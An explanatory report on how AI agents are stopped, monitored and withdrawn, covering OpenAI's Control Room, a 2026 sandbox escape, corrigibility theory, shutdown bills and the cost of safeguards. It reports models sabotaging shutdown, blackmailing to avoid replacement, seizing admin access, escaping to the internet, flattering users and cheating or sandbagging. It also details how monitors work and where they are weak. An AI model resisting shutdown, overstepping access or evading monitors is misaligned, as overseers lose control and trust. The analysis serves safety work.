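The agent keeps going only while the model produces text and the surrounding software carries out the tool calls in it. The firm can cut off either. But cutting off the text leaves a lot running, such as a database query that has already started, emails waiting in a queue and any code the agent has deployed. A stop order should therefore do several things:

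1. The gate that checks tool calls refuses every new call from the run and its helpers.
2. The firm cancels the run's credential, so that programs the agent started elsewhere can't use it.
3. The database finishes or rolls back the change in progress, so that no customer is left half merged.
4. The email system holds everything the run has queued.
5. An engineer looks for code and scheduled jobs that the agent left behind.

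Stopping every copy is harder, because an agent may have created a helper that isn't on any list. The firm can address this by making permissions expire. If every tool call needs a permit that lasts one minute, and the firm renews permits only for registered runs, an unregistered helper stops within a minute, even if nobody has found it.

### Control Room

OpenAI uses a similar idea for its own research. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the company's central stopping system connects every research job that runs a model, including the runs that produce training data, tests of finished models and data processing. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) described how a halt order travels:

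1. A monitoring model reads a job's reasoning and actions and finds a possible problem. Depending on the risk, it either alerts staff or pauses the job itself.
2. The monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room, which marks the job as stopped.
3. The job asks for more model output, as it must at every step.
4. The inference engine, the software that runs the model, checks whether the job still has permission. It finds the mark and refuses.

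The agent's cooperation isn't needed at any point, and the order doesn't have to reach the machine where the agent's tools are running.

The whole process takes at most 35 seconds after Control Room receives the order. The delay comes from a cache, which temporarily stores recent permissions so that the engine doesn't have to check with Control Room at every request. Until the stored permission expires, a stopped job can still get output. OpenAI is working to shorten the delay and eventually remove it.

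If Control Room breaks down, or if someone switches it off or tampers with it, the inference engines refuse all requests until it works again. Engineers call this failing closed. If the engines kept accepting requests instead, an agent could escape all future halt orders by crashing Control Room. This is a realistic concern because OpenAI's agents had taken administrator control of another internal service in July.

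Failing closed means that one fault in Control Room can halt harmless research across the company. It would also be the wrong choice for a system that is dangerous to stop suddenly. An agent that adjusts the cooling in a chemical plant should hand over to a simple controller or a person when its supervision fails.

Control Room covers research. The Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) reported in November that the fail-closed mechanism covered all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs and was being extended to others. The company has separate means of taking a model offline for customers. Neither would affect a copy of the weights on someone else's computers, since that copy would run without needing permission from OpenAI's engines.

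### Where the time goes

A 35-second halt sounds slow for an agent that can delete a company's database in nine, but it is a small part of the time an agent may have. The targets that OpenAI set in August allow 30 minutes for an alert and another 30 for human review. If every stage takes as long as it is allowed, the maintenance agent's exposure at 20 changes a second would be:

| Stage | Time | Share of the window | Changes |
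|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 1,800 seconds | 49.5% | 36,000 |
| Human review | 1,800 seconds | 49.5% | 36,000 |
| Halt | 35 seconds | 1% | 700 |

When an alert arrives sooner, human review takes up most of the window. If the monitor takes 12 minutes to raise the alert, a full 30-minute review and the halt bring the window to 2,555 seconds, 70% of it spent on review. The agent makes 51,100 changes in that time. If the monitor pauses the agent first and people review the alert afterwards, the window shrinks to 755 seconds and the agent makes 15,100 changes.

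Pausing first is usually the better rule because a pause is easy to reverse. A mistaken pause wastes half an hour of work, while waiting by mistake may lose data that nobody can restore. OpenAI has moved in this direction for the violation it worries about most, a model reaching the internet during training. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reported that OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection, and that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has connected anyway.

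### The September stop failure

On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI agent in a training sandbox reached the public internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful query, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. OpenAI had expected the training run to stop automatically at that point, but it didn't. Staff stopped it manually about two and a half hours after the alert.

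Detection worked well, and a person responded almost at once. But the link between the alert and the halt failed, and nobody compensated for the failure for two and a half hours. Including the 12 minutes before the alert, the maintenance agent could have made about 194,000 changes. If the halt had worked and taken 35 seconds, the total would have been 15,100.

The quick acknowledgement may have been part of the problem, since an acknowledged alert looks as if someone is dealing with it. A week later, OpenAI proposed an automatic pause for unacknowledged alerts, but that wouldn't have helped here. A better rule would keep the countdown to the pause going until someone stops the run or records a reason for letting it continue.

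TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reported that OpenAI suspended training, tests and tool use for its most capable models. The company also abandoned the model involved and planned a new training run with further work on alignment. It intended to resume the suspended work after validating its fixes and testing its defences against more attacks. Control Room, which the company described in November, addresses the fault directly but has only a short record so far.

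A firm can only learn whether its stop works by using it. Suppose the maintenance agent's automatic stop fails one time in 20. An engineer who tests it with a false alert once a month has a 46% chance of seeing at least one failure in a year (1 − 0.95¹²). With a weekly drill, the chance is 93%. The drill should use the real alert and stop mechanisms, because each can pass its own test while the connection between them is broken.

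### Why a system might resist being stopped

The September agent didn't need to resist being stopped, because the stop never reached it. A more capable agent might resist, even with no wish to survive. An agent that is trying to finish a task has a reason to avoid being switched off, because that would prevent it from finishing.

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong (2015) called an agent corrigible if it cooperates when its programmers try to correct it, despite having an incentive not to. A corrigible agent lets them alter it or turn it off, and doesn't deceive or manipulate them. It also repairs a broken safety measure, or at least reports it, and makes sure any new agents it builds are corrigible too.

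Writing down a goal that produces this behavior is surprisingly difficult. Suppose finishing the duplicates task is worth 10 to the maintenance agent, being shut down is worth 0, and there is a 50% chance that an engineer will press the stop button. The agent's expected value is 5 if it leaves the button alone and 10 if it disables the button.

The designers might try to fix this by rewarding shutdown. If they make shutdown worth 12, the agent does best by getting the engineer to press the button, perhaps by misbehaving on purpose. If they make it worth exactly 10, the agent has no reason to prevent or cause the press.

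Soares and colleagues examined a more careful version of this balancing, called utility indifference. It removes the agent's incentive to influence whether the button is pressed, but it also leaves the agent with no reason to keep the button working. If the maintenance agent were about to deploy code that would accidentally break the stop command, it would gain nothing by checking. The researchers concluded that none of the proposals they had examined met all their requirements.

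### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) models a machine whose goal is to satisfy a human's preferences but which is uncertain what those preferences are. The human's decision to stop it therefore gives the machine useful information about them.

Suppose the maintenance agent is considering a large merge. It thinks there is a 0.6 probability that the merge is worth +10 to the firm and a 0.4 probability that it is worth −10. An engineer knows which is true. The agent has three options:

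- Merge at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2
- Switch itself off: 0
- Propose the merge and let the engineer veto it: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The agent does best by leaving the decision to the engineer, who will block the merge only when it is harmful. The agent would lose 4 by disabling the veto, so it has a reason to keep the veto even without a special reward for obedience.

This result depends on the engineer being right. Let p be the agent's estimate of the chance that the merge is good, and let e be the chance that the engineer makes the wrong decision, whether by vetoing a good merge or allowing a bad one. The values become:

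merge at once = 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

wait for the engineer = 10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10(p − e)

When the merge is more likely to be good than bad, waiting is better only if the engineer is wrong less often than the agent expects to be, that is, if e is less than 1 − p.

| Agent's confidence (p) | Engineer's error rate (e) | Merge at once | Wait | The agent prefers to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
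| 0.6 | 0 | 2 | 6 | Wait |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 2 | 5 | Wait |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 2 | 2 | Either |
| 0.99 | 0 | 9.8 | 9.9 | Wait, by a very small margin |
| 0.99 | 0.05 | 9.8 | 9.4 | Merge at once |

Tired approvers weaken the agent's incentive to wait in the same way. In Anthropic's test of its coding agent, people refused only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. If the engineer catches that share of bad merges and approves every good one, waiting is worth about 2.5, only slightly more than the 2 from acting at once. A small loss from delay would then be enough to make acting at once the better choice for the agent.

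The more serious weakness is that the agent may be confident and wrong. An agent that is 99% sure it is right will override an engineer who is wrong 5% of the time. The firm is better off if that confidence is justified, but if the agent is sure only because it has misunderstood what the firm wants, it will resist when the engineer most needs to stop it. Carey (2018) made this objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showing that a machine may ignore a shutdown command if its designers made a mistake in its starting assumptions.

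The game is still a useful guide to design. It suggests that developers should avoid training agents to be certain about what people want, and that careful approvers make an agent's cooperation more worthwhile. A particular language model doesn't necessarily calculate expected values from a fixed goal, so researchers have to test what it will do rather than predict it from the game.

### What shutdown tests have found

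In a shutdown test, researchers give a model a task, include a sign that it is about to be switched off, and watch whether it interferes. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) did this with simple tasks in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*. Most of the models usually allowed the shutdown, but several leading ones sometimes sabotaged it to finish the task, even when instructed not to interfere. In one setup, a model sabotaged the shutdown in 97% of runs.

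Small changes in the instructions had large effects. Models resisted shutdown less when the researchers stated more clearly that the models had to allow it. Surprisingly, they were more likely to disobey this instruction when it was in the system prompt, where developers put their most important rules.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda, at Google DeepMind, argued in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) that the models were mostly confused about which instruction took priority. When they told the models plainly that the shutdown took priority over the task, the resistance disappeared. But Schlatter and colleagues found that some of the models they tested still resisted when given clearer instructions.

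Other tests threaten a model with replacement. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues placed models from several developers in a fictional company, where many of them blackmailed an executive to avoid being replaced. The scenario was contrived and left the model few other ways to keep its position. But Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail much more often when its written reasoning treated the situation as real than when it suspected a test, so the scenario's artificiality is not a reason to dismiss the result.

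None of these 2025 studies shows a lasting wish to survive. Persistence at a task explains most of what the researchers saw, and that is reason enough for concern. A stop command is a restriction, and the long-running model that OpenAI described in July 2026 showed the same persistence when it ran into restrictions.

The maintenance firm should therefore tell its agent plainly that a stop order overrides the task, which is easy to do and probably helps. It should also build the stop to work even if the agent ignores that instruction. The agent has deployment rights, so the gate, the permits and the credential service must all run on systems where it can't deploy code.

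### Withdrawing a deployed model

Halting a run takes seconds, but withdrawing a model that people are using can take days. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily, including when they expressed doubts, anger or reckless plans. OpenAI gave the timeline in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025):

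| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Friday, April 25 | Released the update |
| Sunday, April 27 | Concluded that the model was misbehaving, and changed its standing instructions late that night to reduce the harm |
| Monday, April 28 | Began restoring the previous version |
| Tuesday, April 29 | Finished, after about 24 hours |

OpenAI could have switched the model off much faster, but it took a day to move a very large number of users to the older version so that the service would stay stable. Changing the instructions reduced the harm before the replacement was ready.

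OpenAI took longer to detect the problem and decide to withdraw the update than to roll it back. The update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers had said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision. The rollback restored the old model exactly, but OpenAI couldn't take back the advice the new one had given over four days.

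This withdrawal was unusually easy because few people relied on a three-day-old update. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, including some who had grown attached to the older model, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. Given ChatGPT's size, that was probably still hundreds of thousands of people.

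Firms depend on models in a different way. The maintenance firm has written its instructions, merge tests and monitoring rules around how one model behaves, and another model may behave differently under all of them. Its staff may also have lost the capacity to do the work themselves. If the agent merges 2,000 duplicates a day and the staff can manage 40, a five-day withdrawal leaves 9,800 unmerged. That backlog would do little harm, but a backlog of security fixes or insurance claims could do a great deal.

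A developer that knows this has more reason to hesitate as more customers build on the model, so the decision time in the intervention window tends to grow. The firm can make itself easier to cut off by testing a second model in advance, with read-only access, and by running without the agent for one day every few months. The developer can withdraw a model in stages, for example by first removing its access to tools while leaving it able to answer questions.

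Withdrawal is also easier to order if it is reversible, because someone who withdraws a model on weak evidence can bring it back if the evidence turns out to be wrong. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. One of its reasons was that its models had sometimes misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement. The disadvantage of keeping a withdrawn model's weights is that they can still be stolen.

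### Why nobody can recall released or stolen weights

A model's weights are a file, which can be copied without removing the original. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. Downloading it takes about 19 minutes over a connection of one gigabit per second.

The developer can't build a remote off switch into the weights file, because weights are only numbers that other software multiplies. Any check for permission has to be in that software, and whoever holds the weights can run them with software that lacks the check. Control Room works because OpenAI owns the engines that run its models.

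Meta lost control of LLaMA's weights in 2023 within about a week of offering them to approved researchers, when someone posted them for anyone to download. Meta asked websites to take down copies, but this did not remove the ones on people's own machines. When OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it acknowledged in the accompanying safety report that attackers could retrain the models to remove their safeguards, and that it could not then add new protections or revoke access.

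Stolen weights are worse in one respect, because the developer may not know who has them or that anyone does. Once the weights are out, the developer can warn likely victims, help the police and strengthen defences against whatever the model can do, but the effective measures all come earlier. A developer can keep the weights encrypted, limit how fast data can leave the machines that hold them, and offer a new model through its own service for some months before deciding whether to publish the weights.

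Publishing a model's weights makes its release irreversible, but it also lets firms that run the model inspect its full reasoning and internal activity, and protects them from a sudden withdrawal. This tradeoff is reasonable if the model could do only limited harm in anyone's hands, but not if it is near the thresholds at which developers consider pausing their own training.

### Proposed US shutdown laws

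As of late November 2026, Congress had not passed a law requiring AI developers to be able to shut down their models. The leading proposal is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in the House on July 23, after the Hugging Face break-in. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the technical ability to slow them down, suspend them or shut them down, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026).

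Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that the bill would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. One such emergency is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model takes a risky action that its developer did not intend, according to a news report republished by the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu.

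Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would let AI companies keep control of the shutdown switch. Stan reported that Senator Rand Paul blocked the bill in September, and that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an executive order on September 18. The order requires state officials to promote a shutdown mechanism for the most advanced models and test it regularly. OpenAI's automatic stop failed two days later, which supports the case for regular testing.

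The House bill may still have time to pass. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported on November 26 that Lieu, the new chair of the House Democratic caucus, wanted it passed in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress in January. Bills that haven't passed by then lapse, and their sponsors have to introduce them again.

Experts doubt that a switch would be enough. According to a Bloomberg report cited by Stan, large models run in data centres around the world that engineers design to keep working when any one part fails, and a company may not control all of these centres. Control Room suggests that a developer can overcome much of this difficulty on its own machines by making every job depend on a permission that the developer can refuse. Where other companies host the model, the developer would need contracts that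 require them to comply when it refuses permission.

A federal order would be too slow for an incident like the PocketOS deletion, or even the September one, because officials would have to learn of the problem, understand it and decide what to do. It would be more useful for withdrawing a deployed model when the developer hesitates for fear of losing revenue or angering customers. At present, that decision rests almost entirely with the developer. The bill would give it to someone who doesn't profit from the model but knows less about it. In the off-switch game, a veto is less useful the more often the person holding it is wrong. Neither bill could bring back weights that are already outside the developer's control.

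## What the safeguards cost

A firm pays for every safeguard on its maintenance agent, though much of the cost never appears on a bill. This safety cost has four parts, and the firm has to measure each one differently:

| Cost | How to measure it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | The computing power that monitors, logs and backups use, divided by what the agent uses | A second model reads every run |
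| Delay | The extra time before the work is ready, multiplied by the value of an hour | Emails wait in a queue for an hour |
| Human attention | The number of decisions, multiplied by the time each takes | An engineer approves a release |
| Capability given up | What the agent completes with the safeguard, compared with what it completes without it | The agent makes 5 edits a second instead of 20 |

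One safeguard can have several of these drawbacks. If an engineer needs 30 seconds to approve a release but only gets to it after two hours, the firm loses 30 seconds of the engineer's attention and the release is delayed by two hours. Some drawbacks are smaller than they look. At 5 edits a second, the agent takes 10 minutes instead of two and a half to edit 3,000 records, but the delay matters only if someone is waiting.

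### The 20% estimate for monitoring

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring system used "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored". Inference means running a model to produce output, rather than adjusting its weights. Reinforcement learning involves a lot of inference because the model has to produce the attempts that software scores.

The 20% is the amount of monitoring relative to the work monitored, and OpenAI didn't monitor everything. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) treated it as a fifth of a whole computing cluster. That would be too high even if the cluster ran only monitored work and its monitoring, because 20 units of monitoring for every 100 units of work is 20 out of 120, or a sixth.

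To find the overhead across all inference, multiply:

overhead = share of inference monitored × 20%

OpenAI did not say how much of its compute it monitors, as The Next Web pointed out, so the shares used here are hypothetical. If OpenAI monitors a third of its inference, the overhead is about 6.7% of all inference. If inference is also half of the company's computing, the overhead is about 3.3% of all its computing. The monitored share has probably risen since, because in September OpenAI extended monitoring to all customer use of Astra with tools, at what it called a "significant compute cost".

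OpenAI also said that the cost varied substantially between workloads, which is what one would expect from a system with several stages. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers, from activation classifiers to a full investigation, before people respond. Suppose, in a simpler system with three layers, that:

- the classifiers check every run and use 1% as much compute as the run itself
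- a reviewing model uses 50% as much but reads only 30% of runs
- an investigator uses four times as much as the run but sees only 1% of runs

The total overhead is 1% + 15% + 4% = 20%. Most of it comes from the reviewing model, so the easiest way to save compute would be to send that model fewer runs. If the classifiers sent it 15% of runs instead of 30%, the overhead would fall to 12.5%, but the system would probably miss more misconduct.

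### Pauses and slower research

The 20% does not include the time OpenAI lost. After the Hugging Face break-in, the company stopped running its most capable models on research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It fairly quickly restored a limited way to execute code, then decided job by job what could restart.

In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. Many jobs involving Astra were also waiting to move to more secure systems, with safety and alignment work given priority. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no dollar figure.

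A two-week pause in training may delay a release by less than two weeks, or not at all if the company needs another month to prepare the product for customers anyway. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company still expected to ship new models soon and that the pause affected later releases. OpenAI released Astra 16 days after the announcement. A company can also recover part of the cost by using the idle chips for other work.

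The delay from an open-ended hold is harder to estimate. According to eWeek, OpenAI hadn't said in August when its largest run would resume. By October 23, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described frontier training as resuming with stronger defences, but frontier training includes other runs, so this doesn't confirm that the largest one had resumed. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that a pause should last until a developer meets a safety standard, rather than for a fixed time. Under such a rule, a developer can shorten the delay by producing good evidence sooner that it meets the standard.

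### The price of a model that people can monitor

A developer may also have to choose between a more capable model and one that is easier to monitor. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) uses the term "monitorability tax" for what the developer gives up by choosing the easier-to-monitor model.

OpenAI trained models of different sizes. The largest used about 100 times as much compute as the smallest in pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training. OpenAI then trained each one with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and programming tasks. It ran every model at several levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much a model writes before it answers, and compared the monitorability of models that did equally well on standard tests.

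A smaller model that reasoned for longer could match a larger model that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. OpenAI explains that a larger model does more computing for each token, so more of its reasoning can take place internally.

The smaller model needed more inference compute to do this. OpenAI showed the multiples on a chart but gave no general figure in its text, since the amount depends on which models a developer compares. Inference compute is roughly proportional to the model's size times the number of tokens it writes. If a model with 100 billion weights solves a problem in 1,000 tokens and one with 10 billion weights needs 20,000, the smaller model uses twice as much compute (10 × 20,000 against 100 × 1,000). The user may also wait longer, which OpenAI did not include in its comparison.

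A developer willing to use twice the compute could instead let the larger model reason for longer. OpenAI found that the smaller model was slightly less capable than the larger one used this way, but much easier to monitor. The evidence is limited because OpenAI trained each model only once, one model didn't fit the pattern, and the capability tests covered the same subjects as the training.

Asking questions afterwards may be cheaper, because the developer generates the extra text only when it wants a closer look. When OpenAI asked its models follow-up questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?", monitors did better, especially if the models had originally reasoned little. The improvement was smaller when the monitor saw only the model's reply, without the new reasoning, so a firm that rents a model and can't see its reasoning would benefit less.

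Keeping a model inspectable could take much more computing power if it means refusing an efficient design. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future* (Kahn, 2026) describes looped transformers, which pass a token through the same block of layers several times without writing anything down in between. Studies have found that they can match ordinary transformers with 50% to 90% less computing power. A developer that rejected the design would therefore need two to ten times as much computing power for the same performance, compared with a 20% overhead for monitoring. A developer can compromise by using loops in only part of a model. OpenAI said it had limited their use in Astra to keep the reasoning legible.

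Other work suggests that safeguards don't have to be expensive. *Monitorable-by-design architectures for a post-Astra world* (2026) proposes confining dangerous abilities to separate modules, so that a monitor can see when a model uses them. It estimates that the loss of capability would be equivalent to a few percentage points of cost. The model would also run only some modules for each token, which might more than offset this loss. However, this is only a proposal, and the estimate is based on similar designs.

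Experiments on small models found no consistent trade-off between capability and ease of monitoring. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, a model with 1.5 billion weights became easier to monitor on mathematics as it became more capable, but often harder to monitor on other subjects. A model with 4 billion weights became harder to monitor on mathematics as it became more capable. Training the smaller model to follow instructions made it very easy to monitor but substantially worse at its tasks.

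A developer may also face a choice between monitorability and good behavior. Korbak and colleagues suggest going back to an earlier version of a model if it becomes harder to monitor during training, but they would accept a small loss of monitorability in return for a dramatic improvement in alignment. OpenAI made a similar judgment about Astra. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misconduct as the previous model. This is good evidence of better behavior only if the monitors could still detect misconduct, and other tests had shown that Astra was harder to monitor. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* reported that OpenAI had promised not to accept further losses "beyond a limit" but had not explained how it would define that limit.

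### Human attention

For the firm with the maintenance agent, the largest cost may be its engineers' time. In Waghmare and Sufi's recorded runs, their gate would have asked for 1,904 approvals in 1,209 harmless runs, or about 1.6 per run. If the firm has 1,000 runs a day and each approval takes 30 seconds, the engineers spend:

1.6 × 1,000 × 30 = 48,000 seconds, or about 13 hours a day

Assuming each approval takes 30 seconds, the approvals amount to nearly two full-time jobs. They would take 53 hours at 2 minutes each and about 2 hours at 5 seconds each, though hardly anyone could check a database change properly in 5 seconds.

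The length of the runs matters even more. If each run makes 400 calls and needs 87 approvals, the firm would need 725 hours of attention a day. If only irreversible calls needed approval, which Anthropic estimates make up 0.8% of calls, the firm would need about 27 hours a day, and batch approvals would reduce that further.

Checking alerts also takes time. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) tested AI models as auditors on records of agents that had cheated or deliberately underperformed. When set to flag 5% of innocent runs, the best auditors caught nearly all the cheating and about 80% of the deliberate underperformance. More sensitive auditors raised more false alarms. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* gives a ratio of 3,000 false alarms to 2,000 real catches. At that ratio, if a person needs 10 minutes to check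 each alarm, each real catch takes 25 minutes of checking, including 15 minutes spent on false alarms.

A firm can replace much of this reading with computing, but that can also be expensive. Computing for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in cost roughly $300 per transcript. Hall and Thompson note that METR had to ask OpenAI to raise its limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. A firm could afford such an investigation for a rare disaster but not for 1,000 routine runs a day.

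### When safeguards let a firm do more

Safeguards can also make an agent more useful to a firm, because the firm can delegate work that would otherwise be too risky. Suppose the safeguards on the maintenance agent cost $1,017 a day: $667 for 13.3 hours of approvals at $50 an hour, $200 for monitoring, and $150 for backups and drills. Whether they pay for themselves depends on what the firm would do without them.

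| | A cautious firm | A bold firm |
|---|---|---|
| Without safeguards | The agent only lists duplicates, and staff merge 40 a day | The agent merges 2,000 a day |
| With safeguards | The agent merges 2,000 a day | The agent merges 2,000 a day |
| Benefit | 1,960 more merges at $2 each, or $3,920 a day | One yearly incident costs $20,000 instead of $200,000, saving about $493 a day |
| Result after costs | Gains $2,903 a day | Loses $524 a day |

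The bold firm could break even by cutting its approval time by about four-fifths, perhaps with batch approvals and a classifier. Its calculation also leaves out any harm to customers that it doesn't have to pay for.

There is some evidence that safeguards raise output. The clearest comes from STRATUS, which repaired three times as many cloud faults when it undid failed attempts before trying again. OpenAI's experience with its long-running model also supports this. *OpenAI shares some alignment problems* quotes a statement in which the company credits limited, monitored use with letting it find and address the model's misconduct. Without monitoring, OpenAI might have had to either withdraw a very useful model or run it without seeing what it was doing.

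POLAR, however, lowered most models' scores in the simulated shop tasks. Waghmare and Sufi found that saving copies of files removed only one of the 1,904 approvals. Few of the actions that needed approval were edits to private files, so the copies had little to protect. The maintenance agent would probably benefit more, because most of its changes are database edits. None of these experiments measured how much more work a real firm delegates once it can undo mistakes.

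### Who pays as agents improve

| Cost | What reduces it | What increases it | Who mostly pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Cheap detectors that pass on few runs | Longer runs and wider monitoring | The developer for its own research, and the firm for its own monitors |
| Delay | Secure systems and tests that later projects can reuse | New abilities that need new defences | The developer, and customers waiting for a model |
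| Human attention | Classifiers and batch approvals | More runs and more permission to take irreversible actions | The firm that runs the agent |
| Capability given up | Better recovery, which allows looser limits | Models that reason more without writing it down | The developer, and customers who get a weaker or more expensive model |

Automation is most likely to reduce the human attention that safeguards require. In Anthropic's test, people stopped far fewer dangerous commands than the classifier did, and the classifier took less of their time. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, and believes this will let its safeguards keep up with its models' abilities. Safeguards would then need less staff time but more compute. People would still have to check the models that do the work, especially if those models share the faults of the ones they guard against.

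OpenAI found that a monitor of long runs has to follow the whole run, so monitoring costs can grow faster than the agent's work. A monitor that rereads the entire run after every step reads 5,050 steps in a 100-step run and 80,200 in a 400-step run, about 16 times as many for a run four times as long. Rereading only after every 50 steps would reduce the total for the longer run to 1,800, but the monitor might raise an alarm up to 50 steps late.

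Often one party pays for a safeguard and another benefits from it. An OpenAI spokesperson said in August that the company wouldn't pass the cost of monitoring on to customers, because it came from internal research. OpenAI doesn't expect to make a profit until at least 2030, so for now its investors are in effect paying. The September monitoring covers customers' own use, so that explanation doesn't obviously apply to it.

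When a firm goes without a safeguard, other people may bear the losses. The PocketOS deletion disrupted car rental businesses that had chosen neither the agent nor the backups. A firm that counts only its own losses will therefore tend to spend too little on recovery. If its contracts required it to compensate customers for lost data, it would have to count those losses too.

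## Deciding whether to forgo a system that a less careful developer might build

A developer may pay for every safeguard it can afford and still find a system too dangerous. It can then decline to build the system, but somebody else may build it anyway.

In the strongest version of this replacement argument, a rival with weaker safeguards is able and willing to build the same system. If the careful developer abstains, the blame shifts to the rival, but the system still appears at about the same time, and the public faces more danger than if the careful developer had supplied it. The careful developer also gives up the benefits of building the system, including income that funds its safety research. It loses influence too, because governments and other companies listen more to a company with a leading model.

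### Anthropic's strategy

Anthropic's leaders have defended their company in similar terms. In September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. He calls Anthropic's middle course a "race to the top", in which the company tries to show that a careful developer can succeed commercially, so that competitors copy its safety practices.

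Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) described one way this works. When people join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Amodei says that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible, but Amodei has an interest in the claim and gives no figures.

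There is better evidence that Anthropic's policies have spread. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind later adopted similar frameworks. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, such frameworks have also served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

### The end of the commitment to pause

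According to GovAI, Anthropic committed in that first policy to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic dropped the commitment on February 24, 2026.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that the overall risk depends on several developers. If one paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the paused developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive told TIME more bluntly that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

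The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. For models that could dramatically speed up AI research, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state could not use the model, or its stolen weights, to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plan for these models is a list of projects, such as ambitious security research and keeping logs of all critical development work. Anthropic hopes to meet the industry recommendations but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

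The change was in one respect smaller than it may appear, because Anthropic could always revise the policy, and earlier versions had warned that it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments. But giving up the commitment to pause moved the burden of proof from whoever wants to continue to whoever wants to stop. Anthropic also conceded in February that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it was acting on a prediction when it gave up the commitment.

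### The displacement test

Whether the replacement argument is correct depends mostly on displacement, which is the fall in the chance that a rival builds a more dangerous system because a careful developer built one first. Leaving benefits aside, building lowers the total risk only if:

displacement × risk of the rival's system > risk of one's own system

Suppose, for illustration, that the rival's system would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and the careful developer's would have a 4% chance. If the careful developer abstains, there is an 80% chance that the rival builds its system, so the total risk is 0.8 × 10% = 8%.

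If building first cuts the rival's chance to 60%, it averts 2 percentage points of risk and adds 4. The total rises to 10%, so building fails the test. If building first cuts the rival's chance to 20%, it averts 6 points and the total falls to 6%, so building passes. (Adding the two risks slightly overstates the total, because both systems could cause a catastrophe.)

Being safer than the rival is therefore not enough to justify building. In this example, the rival's system is two and a half times as dangerous, but the careful developer still has to cut the rival's chance of building by more than half.

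Benefits can change the result, but the developer should count only those the public would lose if the developer abstained. Suppose the system's benefits are worth as much as averting 5 points of risk. If the rival is 80% likely to supply the same benefits, abstaining would lose an expected 20% of their value, or 1 point. In the failing case, building would then avert 2 points of risk and provide 1 point of benefit but add 4 points of risk, so it would still fail.

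The replacement argument, that a less careful rival will build the system anyway, also weakens one reason for building it. The more certain the rival is to build, the fewer benefits the public loses if the careful developer abstains, unless the rival would keep those benefits to itself. The careful developer loses revenue by abstaining whether or not the rival builds, which gives others a reason to check its estimates.

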